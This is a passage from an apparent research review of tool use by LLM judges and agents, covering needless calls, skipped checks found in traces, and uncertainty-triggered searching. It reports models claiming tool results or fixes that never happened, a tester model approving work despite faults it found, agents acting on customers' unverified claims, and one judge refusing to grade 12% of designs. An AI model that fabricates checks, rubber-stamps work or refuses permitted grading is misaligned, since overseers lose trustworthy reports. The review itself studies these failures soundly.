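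The second proposed cause is the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer, and a right answer earns the same reward no matter how many calls the model made. This sets c to zero in the earlier formula for a single claim, so even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models this way and counted their calls on competition problems. The 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. It also became far more accurate than it was before any tool training, so the increase in calls alone doesn't show that the extra ones were needless.

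A follow-up experiment continued the training but deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call when the answer was right. Compared with training on correctness alone, the 7B model made two thirds fewer calls across three tests and lost about 1 point of accuracy. The 32B model made 61% fewer calls and became slightly more accurate. Many of the calls encouraged by the original reward were therefore unnecessary. But the lack of a penalty for calls best explains the harmless ones, because rewarding right answers already discourages calls that make answers wrong.

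### Tools that cannot help

Testing for irrelevant calls requires cases where the model should not call a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) has one task where every available tool is plausible but unsuitable, and another where the request needs a tool but the model has none. Zeng and colleagues used a similar test from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The leading models wrongly called a tool in 19.8% of cases, and the open models in 37.5%.

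Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, identify one reason models call tools needlessly, which is that a request can supply the inputs a tool takes even when the tool is irrelevant. In their example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool checks Nintendo Switch games, so it cannot help, but the request includes the game title and region it takes as inputs.

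The researchers built 5,050 cases like this and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models began a call in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, but in at most 0.16% when the researchers paired tools and requests at random. The highest rate reached 90% when the tool had four more inputs that the request could also fill.

The team tested whether the matching inputs caused the calls by replacing one input with another that the request could not fill. The tool was as useless as before, but the call rate fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. The team also found connections inside the models that promoted or discouraged these calls. Adjusting the strength of these connections cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 30.4% to 4.3%, while a prompt telling the model to refuse unsuitable tools cut the rate only to 19.9%.

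The models were small and handled single requests, and Liu and colleagues checked only whether the model's most likely first step was a call. But the finding could matter for judges, because their tools often accept almost any input. For example, a word counter takes any text and a search engine takes any claim. If judges have the same bias, a designer could try giving tools narrower inputs. A letter counter might require the letter to count and the minimum number stated in the task, which a request to judge the warmth of a condolence note would not supply.

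A model can also call a suitable tool too early. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) includes "premature" tools in its tests, such as one for updating a calendar event when the model doesn't yet know the event's ID. A judge would make a similar mistake if it ran a program's tests before installing the program.

### Searching for answers that don't exist

Sometimes no tool can help because the question has no answer. For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concern the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and others leave out essential information. The right response to such questions is to decline, point out the problem or ask for clarification.

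The researchers tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct refusals on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

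Xie and colleagues suggest that search misleads models because documents rarely mention what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models correctly refused to answer only 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved evidence seemed to support an answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when all of it indicated that there was none.

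However, these two groups contain different questions, and some unanswerable questions are easier to recognize than others. In a more direct test, the researchers supplemented the collection with documents indicating that a question had no answer. Correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because searches rarely returned the new documents.

They also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each correct response, they removed searches from the end of the run to find the smallest number that still produced a correct response. The models made 0.62 searches per question on average and needed 0.36, so they searched about 70% more than the minimum. That is only about one extra search for every four questions. As with the hindsight optimum, the models could not have known the minimum in advance.

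A judge is in a similar position when it searches for evidence on a matter of taste. It may find a page with a confidently stated opinion and treat that opinion as conclusive.

### How a needless call can harm a verdict

Noisy or contradictory tool results can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Wu and colleagues' "Sky Blue" question is an example from a model that answers questions. The evidence from judges is less direct. Findeis and colleagues saw accuracy fall on simple code after they added code execution, and suggested noise as the reason. Confirming this would require giving the judge accurate and corrupted versions of the same result and comparing its verdicts.

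A correct result can also lead a judge to focus on the wrong thing. If a program counts 212 words in one condolence letter and 180 in another, the judge may start to treat length as important. Findeis and colleagues' system similarly preferred the more factual response after fact-checking a refusal and a dangerous answer.

The closest evidence from other models comes from an experiment by Paturi and colleagues. The number of questions that models answered fell most when the tool's function was close to the subject of the question. When the tool calculated definite integrals, the median model answered only 37% of the questions about indefinite integrals. An instruction saying that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised Llama 3.3 70B's overall score from 38.0% to 83.6%. But it also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's use of tools on questions that needed them, from 94.4% to 72.4%.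 Many of these models failed by declining to answer, which is different from giving a measurement too much weight. The evidence for that second kind of harm in judges consists of argument and a few examples.

Each call also makes the judge's context longer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy on simple problems to longer context, but they did not test this, and GLM-4.6 lost 5 points while making hardly any calls.

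Qian and colleagues observed long exchanges with tools that ended in wrong answers. On MATH, GPT-4o mini fell from 73.0% without tools to 54.5% with them, while making 2.55 calls per problem. GPT-4o made 0.27 calls per problem and stayed at about 79%. A longer exchange adds chances for mistakes as well as text, so these results don't isolate the effect of length. Adding the same amount of neutral text to the prompt would isolate it. The claim that longer context harms judges so far rests only on argument.

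Every tool call delays the verdict, because the judge has to wait for the result. The delay makes the verdict worse only if the judge runs out of time or turns, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when Xu and colleagues tested it as a judge.

The financial cost is easier to measure. Xie and colleagues divide the total cost of a set of questions by the number of correct responses:

cost per correct response = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500n) / number of correct responses

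Here g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads and n is the number of searches. The formula counts each search as equal in cost to 500 generated tokens. At the prices the paper quotes, $5 for 1,000 searches and $0.60 for a million generated tokens, a search costs as much as about 8,300 generated tokens, so the measure seems to understate the cost of searching.

Even so, the experiments clearly show needless searching. When the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 3 searches to 19, its cost per correct response almost doubled and its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.1%. Searching a noisy collection of web pages instead of current Wikipedia made correct responses 3.6 times as expensive for six models, although their accuracy hardly changed.

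These figures come from models that answer questions, but a judge's calls cost money in the same way. At half a cent per search, one needless search for each of a million verdicts would add $5,000. The expense doesn't make any verdict worse unless the budget is fixed and the money runs out before the judge reaches a case that needs checking.

### Cheap insurance and a record for audit

A call can be worth making even if it usually confirms the judge's view. If a judge gets 3% of letter counts wrong, a few lines of code can catch those mistakes. At the earlier figure of $2 for a wrong verdict, a perfect check saves 6 cents per count on average, far more than a short script costs to run.

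The argument for calling a tool holds when the tool is more reliable than the judge, doesn't make the same errors as the judge, and has an expected benefit that outweighs the resources it uses. The argument is stronger when mistakes are serious. Xie and colleagues point out that long searches can be justified in medical diagnosis and that legal research requires exhaustive coverage, while stopping early suits casual conversation.

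Some calls that look redundant may meet these conditions, such as GPT-5.5's use of a calculator for multiplication. ReTool-32B's extra calls did not, since the model became more accurate after training removed most of them. A call that often makes right answers wrong is not a useful precaution, even if it uses no extra time or compute.

The audit argument for tool calls is that they leave evidence in the trace. If a user disputes a verdict, a reviewer can rerun the judge's letter count in seconds. The record is useful if the check concerns a claim that decided the verdict and someone reads at least a sample of the traces. An irrelevant call can make the audit worse, because a page of word-frequency data may make a verdict about sincerity look better supported than it is. Qian and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy and the number of calls. They didn't test whether such records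 help reviewers catch more errors.

A designer who wants the record can also get it without letting the result affect the verdict. The judge gives its verdict first, then a separate program runs the check and stores the result. If the verdict and the result conflict, the system sends the case to a person.

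## Studies of recorded runs: skipped checks and surplus calls

A stored trace lets a reviewer rerun a check and lets researchers look for checks that a model never made. Skipped checks can't be identified from final scores, because a model that guesses correctly scores the same as one that checked. Most studies of traces concern agents and models that answer questions, but one recent paper compares the number of tool calls current judges made with the number their task required.

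### What the final answer hides

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a judge can learn from an agent's final reply alone. In a simulated support desk, a scripted program handles each request correctly, and a second program then adds one fault to the run. Four of the fault types leave the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given only the request and the reply seemed to catch 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

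That result was an illusion. The judge had the same text in front of it for the faulty run as for the clean run it came from, so it had no way to tell them apart. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the false alarms:

paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of the matching clean runs flagged)

For these four fault types, the answer is zero. When Mohammadi prompted the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk is simple enough that a script can determine the right step at every point, so judges will probably do worse on traces from real work.

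### Right outcomes without the required information

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for skipped checks in simulated airline customer service. In one example, a customer gives an agent a reservation number and asks to cancel, saying they booked that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent can look up the booking date, but in several runs it took the customer's word and canceled.

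If the customer is telling the truth, the airline's database ends up as it should, so a benchmark that compares only the final state records a success. The IBM researchers call this a near-miss or latent failure.

The second example involves a clinic that gives discounts to some members. A customer booking an appointment gives their customer number and mentions that they are a Gold member. Almost every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership, so anyone who made the same claim would get the discount.

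#### How the detector works

The method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into short Python functions, one set for each tool that can change a record. The function for cancellations, for example, fetches the reservation and compares its date with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs these functions before the agent acts. Rabinovich and colleagues instead replay them on finished runs:

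1. The detector finds each call that changed the database, such as a cancellation.
2. It runs the matching policy function with the same inputs.
3. When the function needs to look something up, the detector searches the earlier part of the trace for that lookup or for another that returns the same information. A list of all flights between two cities, for instance, also shows whether a particular flight is available.
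4. If the trace contains no such lookup, the detector marks the call as uninformed. If the run still ended in the right state, it counts as a near-miss.

One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand to test the detector and found near-misses in 7% of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the search code for step 3, the detector matched every label. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it, the detector still found every near-miss, but only 35% to 41% of the cases it marked were real, so it would have put the near-miss rate at 17% to 20% of runs instead of 7%.

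#### How often it happened

The team ran six models as agents on 50 airline tasks, four times each, using the search code from Claude Sonnet 4.

| Agent | Runs that changed a record (of about 200) | Near-misses, % of all runs | Near-misses, % of runs that changed a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 98 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
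| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 6.1 | 8.4 |

The last column still understates the problem because it includes runs that changed a record but ended in the wrong state. Near-misses are successes by definition, so they make up a larger share of successful runs alone.

Agents also broke the policy outright in 12% to 22% of all runs, and those runs ended in the wrong state. For GPT-5, near-misses and outright violations together made up 20.5% of runs. Near-misses, which a test of the final state would overlook, were 8.5% of runs, or about 41% of that combined total. For the other five agents, the share was between 18% and 26%.

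The agents most often failed to check a flight's status before moving a customer onto it, although the policy allows only flights marked "available". Some also relied on the payment method in the original reservation, which might have expired, without looking up the customer's current payment methods.

Only the runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 have human labels, and the researchers used those same labels to choose the best detector. The detector's accuracy on the other four agents is unknown. Under the rule, an agent that opened the reservation but misread the date would still count as informed, because the only criterion is whether it obtained the information.

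A judge can make the same mistake when it grades an agent's work. If the agent says in its last message that all tests pass, a judge with a terminal can run the tests or simply believe the agent. If the tests do pass, the judge gives the right verdict either way, and only the trace shows whether it ran them.

### Four ways to fail with a tool

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) sorts failures more finely, using 1,000 single questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool for 750 of them, for example to find a company's current price-to-earnings ratio. The other 250 are control questions about common knowledge, such as how dollar-cost averaging works, and the model should answer them directly.

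The tools return invented values that differ from what a model probably remembers. If a model's training data suggests a share price of about $180, the tool might return $247.83. The final answer then shows whether the model used the result. Each run receives one label, and four of the labels describe errors in using tools:

- Tool skipped: the model made no valid call on a question that needed one.
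- Result ignored: it called the tool but didn't use the value that came back.
- Output fabricated: it called the tool and added invented details, such as a date or a statistic that the tool never returned.
- Unnecessary use: it called a tool on a control question.

A fixed program and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each labeled every trace, and the majority label was final. The program checked whether the record contained an executed call and whether the answer contained the returned value. The two models could also recognize a correct paraphrase, which the program would have marked as a failure.

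Soni's main comparison covers 19 models. Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use, which means calling the right tool and reporting its result faithfully, at 86.33%. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Clean use | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated | Unnecessary use (control questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
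| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

On questions that needed a tool, 18 of the 19 models failed most often by not calling it, at rates from 11.8% to 28.5%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result.

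These skips happened despite clear instructions. The finance prompt, for example, requires the model to call a tool whenever the user wants a specific value and not to answer from memory. It also lists the kinds of question that need no tool, such as "Explain X". So 17 of the models may have made almost no unnecessary calls because they were following an explicit rule, which a judge with a vague rubric does not have.

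#### The gap between Llama and Qwen

On the control questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.00% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 8.91%, though both are 2024 models of similar size. The score counts any tool call as a failure, even if the model's answer is correct. Soni concludes that restraint with tools depends more on a model's family and training than on its size.

Soni describes Llama's behavior as "Always-Call", but the model had a skip rate of 24.2% on the questions that needed a tool. The labeling instructions may explain this. Both model judges had to label a run as a skip if it lacked a call to the *expected* tool, so some of the skips recorded for Llama and the other models may have been calls to the wrong tool.

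The labels are also based on the assumption that the tool is always right. A model is labeled as ignoring the result if it doubts a surprising share price and says so instead of reporting it. That is fair here because the prompt defines the tool's value as the truth, but a judge reading search results sometimes has good reason to overrule them.

### Six current judges with antibody tools

The most direct evidence about judges comes from *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (Alpman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026). In this study, AI agents received a starting antibody sequence and a design brief, and each agent returned ten altered versions. Each brief contains three or four strict requirements. One brief requires that the amino acids tyrosine and serine together make up at least 25% of the loops that do most of the binding, and that no single amino acid exceed 40%.

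Six models then judged 500 of these designs against every requirement, producing 1,900 verdicts per model. The models had programs that number the positions in a sequence, count its amino acids, predict its folded shape and measure how exposed each part is. Alpman and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of a fixed program.

The judges were Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Each found every violation in the designs it graded, though Sonnet 5 refused to grade 12% of the designs. Only Luna raised false alarms. Its precision was 94.6%, which means that 5.4% of the violations it reported weren't real. If about a tenth of the requirements were violated, as in designs by the GPT agents without tools, Luna probably raised only about 11 false alarms in 1,900 verdicts.

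#### Why the scores were so high

The researchers defined each requirement as something the tools can measure. Even the rule that altered positions must lie on the surface refers to the *predicted* structure, so running the prediction program settles it by definition. Every claim was therefore fully checkable, and every check was decisive. The result is weak evidence about judges that must also assess whether a design is promising or work out which parts of a mixed rubric a tool can settle.

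The judges also had little freedom to skip a check. Their prompt required them to base every verdict on a tool call, not to count by eye, to send all the sequences in one call, and to quote a number from a tool as evidence. They still chose which tools to call and how often.

The accuracy figures can't rule out skipped checks either. All ten briefs require the new sequence to have the same length as the original, and this requirement accounts for 500 of the 1,900 verdicts. If nearly every design met it, a judge could pass them all on length without measuring any and still be right almost every time.

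#### Three kinds of surplus call

Alpman and colleagues took the number of calls that the fixed program needed as a minimum and counted the judges' calls above it. They divided this surplus into three kinds:

- Redundancy: the judge fetched a result that it already had.
- Batching: it made several calls where one would have done, such as measuring ten sequences one at a time.
- Wrong tool: it called a tool that the task didn't require.

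Most judges made few surplus calls on average, and the main kind varied by model. Redundant and wrong-tool calls match the redundant and irrelevant calls described earlier. Failure to batch is different, because the judge needs all the information but gathers it inefficiently. Such a judge needs to measure several designs in each call, since making fewer calls without batching would leave some designs unmeasured.

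The minimum number of calls is easy to define here because a program can do the whole task. The same method would work for counting letters or running unit tests, but no program can determine how many searches a judge needs to check a biography.

Alpman and colleagues also counted the calls made by the agents that produced the designs. When these agents had a brief but no earlier results to learn from, 7% to 16% of their measurements repeated one they had already made, according to the paper's table, though its text gives 3% to 10%. The agents also measured many designs that they later discarded. The researchers treat the repeats as wasted work but not the discarded designs, since trying out candidates is part of designing, so a count of calls alone would not show how much work was wasted.

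#### When the tool shows only part of the evidence

In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge of computer-use agents agreed with human graders on 95 of 120 tasks, while a hand-written program that inspected the final state of the software agreed with them on 113. The judge read the agent's trace, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at screenshots of those steps. It could ask for more screenshots if the first ones weren't enough.

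Part of the difference comes from the tools. A screenshot of a terminal shows only the latest lines, so a judge may have to guess what scrolled past, and asking for another won't always help. The judge may also have stopped looking too soon. The agreement figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

### Reports from working code reviewers

Some companies use judges with tools to review programmers' changes, and a few of their developers have described what they found in the traces. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes a reviewer that reads a proposed change and searches the surrounding code for problems. The developers replaced its search tools with a newer set that other GitHub products already used. In tests before release, reviews with the new tools cost more and produced fewer useful comments.

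In the traces, the reviewer searched widely, guessed at file names, opened large files and carried all that text into its later reasoning. The tools came with instructions written for a general coding assistant, which may need to understand a whole project. A reviewer usually needs to answer a narrower question, such as whether other code relies on the behavior the change alters.

GitHub rewrote the instructions so that the reviewer starts from the change, forms a specific question, searches for candidates and only then reads the relevant lines. In production, the average review cost about 20% less than in a control group, with no loss of quality large enough to stop the release. The number of tool calls stayed about the same, but more of them returned relevant evidence, so counting calls alone would have missed the improvement. Similar instructions didn't help GitHub's general coding assistant,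 whose tasks often involve exploring.

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described an in-house experiment, which never became a product, that showed the opposite problem. One Claude model built web applications, and another tested them by clicking through them in a browser. At first the tester checked only superficially and missed subtle bugs. It also found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work.

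The engineer read the tester's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised the tester's prompt. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even then, the tester missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tried thoroughly. When a stronger model built the applications, some tasks no longer needed the tester. The account gives no rate for skipped checks and relies on one person's opinion of which verdicts were wrong.

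*Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a code reviewer made by the software company Cursor. According to a forum summary, the developers first used prompts to restrain the reviewer, then reversed them to urge it to investigate anything suspicious. The reviewer could not yet run code to verify its own reports, though the developers planned to allow this, so the reports it hadn't tested that way did not count as skipped checks.

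None of these accounts includes how often a reviewer skips an available check. A limited search found no deployed grader, code reviewer or fact-checker whose developers report that figure, or report that the system claimed to have run checks that never ran.

### Claims of checks that never ran

A model can also write as if it had used a tool when it hadn't. Soni saw this in two small models outside the main comparison, GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B. Neither made a clean tool call on the questions that needed one, yet several of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible figure. The software that reads tool calls may have missed some of Mistral's.

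Soni's finance prompt probably contributed to the false claims. It gives a sample answer that begins with "Per" and a tool's name, so a model that copies the format without calling the tool makes a false claim. Alpman and colleagues' prompt carries a similar risk because it requires every verdict to include a number from a tool, and a judge that skipped the measurement would still have to write something in that field.

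*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examines a related kind of claim in a live multi-agent system, where agents said they had fixed faults in code. For ten such claims, it checks whether the named code exists and is in use where the agent said. Four of the ten failed this check. In two of those four, the agent had named the wrong location, so it may have made the fix somewhere else.

With only ten cases, the true failure rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The claims are also about repairs, not checks. But the remedy would work for a judge, since a program can compare each check mentioned in a verdict with the calls in the trace.

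That program needs testing too. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) reports that two separately written checkers both accepted a tool result that had no matching call, so a fabricated result could have passed both.

### What traces leave out

The same paper describes a fault that makes a model seem to have skipped checks it made. An agent sometimes leaves its message blank and puts its action only in a separate field for tool calls. If the software that prepares the trace copies only the messages, the judge never sees the call. Restoring the missing calls changed the judge's results.

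Even when a trace is complete, a model's labels for it may be unreliable. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge read 1,917 traces and decided whether the tool results supported every factual claim in the answer. It agreed with a formal measure of grounding on 77.6% of them, but chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, because the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and 20.9% passed the formal measure. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

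The figures in *AgentLTL* imply that the judge accepted about 123 answers, of which only about 47 passed the formal measure. This doesn't fit the paper's interpretation of the judge as a stricter version of that measure, because a stricter judge would have accepted almost nothing that the measure rejected.

Soni's three raters agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.69 overall. For unnecessary use, kappa was only 0.23, although the raters gave the same label 95% of the time. Kappa falls sharply when a label is rare, so the low value doesn't show that the labels are mostly wrong. But whether a trace contains an executed call is a simple fact, and the disagreements probably come from model judges misreading it, so a program alone should decide such labels.

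Researchers also need an outside standard for when a model should have checked. Rabinovich and colleagues had a written policy, Soni built questions that required a tool, and Alpman and colleagues had a program that could do the whole task. Kim and Romero (2026) compared agents with human experts on 76 protein-design tasks. According to Romero Lab's leaderboard for these tasks, the agents used scoring tools only about 14% as intensively as the experts. Experts can also check too much, so the lower rate alone doesn't prove that the agents skipped worthwhile checks. Researchers studying a judge with a vague rubric have no policy or expert record to compare it with.

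Finally, a trace doesn't include the result of a check that the model skipped. Paired runs supply that result by repeating the whole case with the tool. When the files or database still exist, researchers can also run just the omitted check. In the cancellation example, one lookup in the saved database would show whether the customer booked that morning. Running a large sample of skipped checks would show how many contradict what the model assumed.

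## Tests of uncertainty as the signal to check

Traces show skipped checks only after the verdict. A rule that triggers a check when the judge is unsure could prevent some of them. This works only if measured uncertainty is high when the judge is likely to be wrong and a tool could correct it. Most tests of the rule use models that answer questions, but several recent experiments measure how well judges' confidence predicts their errors.

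### Five measures of uncertainty

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure a judge's confidence in three ways:

- Stated confidence is a number that the judge writes alongside its verdict.
- Token probability comes from the scores that the model computes for each possible next token. If the scores for the verdicts A and B are l_A and l_B, then p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)), and the confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). With scores of 2 and 0, p(A) is 0.88.
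- Agreement among samples requires running the judge ten times with some randomness. The majority verdict wins, and the confidence is the share of runs that reached it.

Research on question answering adds two more. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. For a written answer, a program can compute the entropy at each token and take the mean or the maximum. Semantic entropy applies the same formula to the meanings of answers, so two wordings of the same answer count together.

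Suppose a model answers ten times where Spain and Portugal signed a treaty. It writes "Tordesillas" four times, "the town of Tordesillas" twice, "Lisbon" three times and "Madrid" once. Counting each wording separately gives 1.85 bits. Grouping them by meaning gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

The other 0.55 bits came only from the choice of words.

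For a pairwise judge, these refinements make little difference. There are only two verdicts and no paraphrases, and entropy rises whenever the larger probability falls, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. The source of the probability matters more. When a judge reasons in writing, the reasoning often settles the verdict before the judge states it, so the last token may have a probability near 1 even though another run would have produced the opposite verdict. Repeated samples can reveal this, but ten runs of the judge may cost more than one search, in which case it would be cheaper to run the search every time.

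### FLARE, Self-RAG and Adaptive-RAG

The rule first became popular in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents from a search. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023) introduced FLARE, a method in which the model decides for each sentence whether to search. The model first drafts the sentence. If the draft contains low-probability tokens, the model uses it as a search query and rewrites the sentence using the results. Searching with the draft helps because a long answer soon reaches subjects that the original question didn't mention.

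FLARE relies on the observation that large models tend to be well calibrated, so a low token probability often indicates missing knowledge. But a token can also have a low probability because several words, such as "signed" and "concluded", fit equally well. DRAGIN, a later method, reduces this problem by ignoring very common words.

Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to search. The model learns to output a special token that requests a search, and other tokens that grade whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer. GPT-4 supplied the original labels for when to search, so the model learned to search on the kinds of questions GPT-4 labeled as needing it. These may not be the questions the model itself gets wrong.

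Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier, based on the small language model T5-large, to estimate how difficult a question is. It then chooses no search, one search, or IRCoT, a procedure that searches repeatedly between reasoning steps. It is a router because it makes this choice before the model has written anything.

### Elaborate methods against plain uncertainty

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 8 such methods with 27 plain measures of uncertainty. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Wikipedia search and six sets of 500 questions. Questions in three sets need a single fact, and those in the other three need several facts combined. They did not test Self-RAG.

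The table averages their results within each group. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. "Similarity of samples" measures agreement by comparing the wording of several answers.

| Method | Single fact: % correct | Searches per question | Several facts: % correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9 | 0 | 23.7 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3 | 1 | 29.5 | 1 |
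| FLARE | 44.5 | 1.85 | 29.5 | 3.34 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0 | 0.83 | 33.6 | 2.87 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 2.15 | 34.0 | 2.88 |
| Mean entropy | 48.7 | 0.71 | 29.6 | 0.97 |
| Similarity of samples | 49.2 | 0.59 | 29.5 | 0.97 |

On single-fact questions, using the plain measures to decide when to search gave slightly higher accuracy than searching every time, with 29% to 41% fewer searches. The accuracy gain is small and may be partly chance, especially as the researchers trained several classifiers on each measure and reported the best one. The reduction in searches is more convincing, and was greatest on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Always searching lowered accuracy on that set from 63.6% to 61.0%, while using mean entropy to decide when to search gave 65.0% accuracy with searches on 30% of the questions.

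On questions that need several facts, the plain uncertainty measures triggered a search almost every time, which was reasonable because the model could answer fewer than a quarter of these questions unaided. But they allowed only one search, so they did no better than always searching once. DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG could search repeatedly and gained about four points.

The elaborate methods also run the language model more often. FLARE needed 2.8 runs per single-fact question, compared with 1.7 for mean entropy. One version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, needed more than 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list only 1.6 for the similarity of samples, but that figure equals one answer plus the average number of searches, so it seems to leave out the extra samples that the measure needs.

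They also tested how well each signal predicted whether the model would fail without a search, using the same ranking score as the earlier probe experiments, on which guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over the six sets, mean entropy scored 0.68, Adaptive-RAG 0.60 and FLARE 0.57. SeaKR, which uses the model's hidden states, scored up to 0.78 on single-fact questions but only 0.37 to 0.56 on the others.

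A threshold chosen on one set of questions usually worked tolerably on another, with accuracy typically falling by less than 4%. But the model tended to search more often on the new questions, and the signals predicted its failures less well. A judge with a threshold chosen on trivia could have similar problems on legal questions.

### Searching again when the evidence looks thin

A judge can also be unsure about evidence it has already found. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *TALE*, describe a judge that decides whether an answer is factually correct by searching the web. It works as follows:

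1. The judge writes a query from the question alone, so that a wrong answer cannot steer the search.
2. It retrieves three results and summarizes them.
3. It reflects on whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and notes what is missing.
4. It writes a better query from these notes and repeats the process.
5. After the last round, it reads all the summaries and reflections and gives a verdict.

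You et al. classify TALE as evidence-triggered, but the published algorithm searches in every case and runs a fixed number of rounds, three by default, even if the first reflection finds the evidence sufficient. The reflection changes what the judge searches for but not whether it searches. TALE's results are therefore mainly evidence for compulsory searching.

Search improved GPT-4o mini's judgments of its own answers. On ambiguous questions, its agreement with three human graders rose from a kappa of 0.38 without search to 0.91 with it, and on questions that combine several facts, from 0.38 to 0.70. Without search, the judges approved too many answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 81% of its own answers to the ambiguous questions, compared with 64% when it could search.

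Agreement with the human graders generally improved up to three rounds, then fell at the fourth for every model tested. Badshah and colleagues suggest that redundant and irrelevant text confused the judge. They did not test a version that stops once the reflection step finds enough evidence, which might avoid the drop and save searches. That would depend on the judge recognizing when it has too little evidence, and the researchers found that some of TALE's errors occurred when the evidence was inconclusive and the judge filled the gap from memory.

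#### Counting pieces of evidence

*UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether to search again by counting the snippets of evidence it has found, so the decision doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. The system checks claims in Urdu, a language with relatively little material online. It searches in Urdu first. If it finds fewer snippets than a threshold, τ, it translates the query into English, searches again, translates the results back and uses both sets. In FIRE, another fact-checker, the model decides whether to search again.

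The researchers tried τ = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on 631 claims and scored the system by the average of its F1 scores for true and false claims. The score rose up to τ = 5, dipped at 7 and recovered at 9, while the cost rose throughout. They chose 5 as the default and compared it with two fixed procedures on two other sets of claims, using the same measure.

| Search procedure | GPT-4o, 233 claims | GPT-4o, 142 claims | GPT-4o, total cost | GPT-4o mini, 233 claims | GPT-4o mini, 142 claims | GPT-4o mini, total cost |
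|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu only | 0.585 | 0.550 | $6.48 | 0.555 | 0.535 | $1.46 |
| English if fewer than 5 snippets | 0.580 | 0.535 | $7.64 | 0.550 | 0.620 | $1.61 |
| Always English | 0.675 | 0.575 | $11.10 | 0.600 | 0.645 | $1.84 |

Always searching in English did best in all four comparisons, and the trigger did better than searching only in Urdu in just one of them. A likely reason is that the number of snippets is a poor measure of their quality, so five loosely related Urdu pages can prevent the English search that would have settled the claim. With GPT-4o mini, the trigger saved only 23 cents over 375 claims.

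### How well confidence predicts a judge's errors

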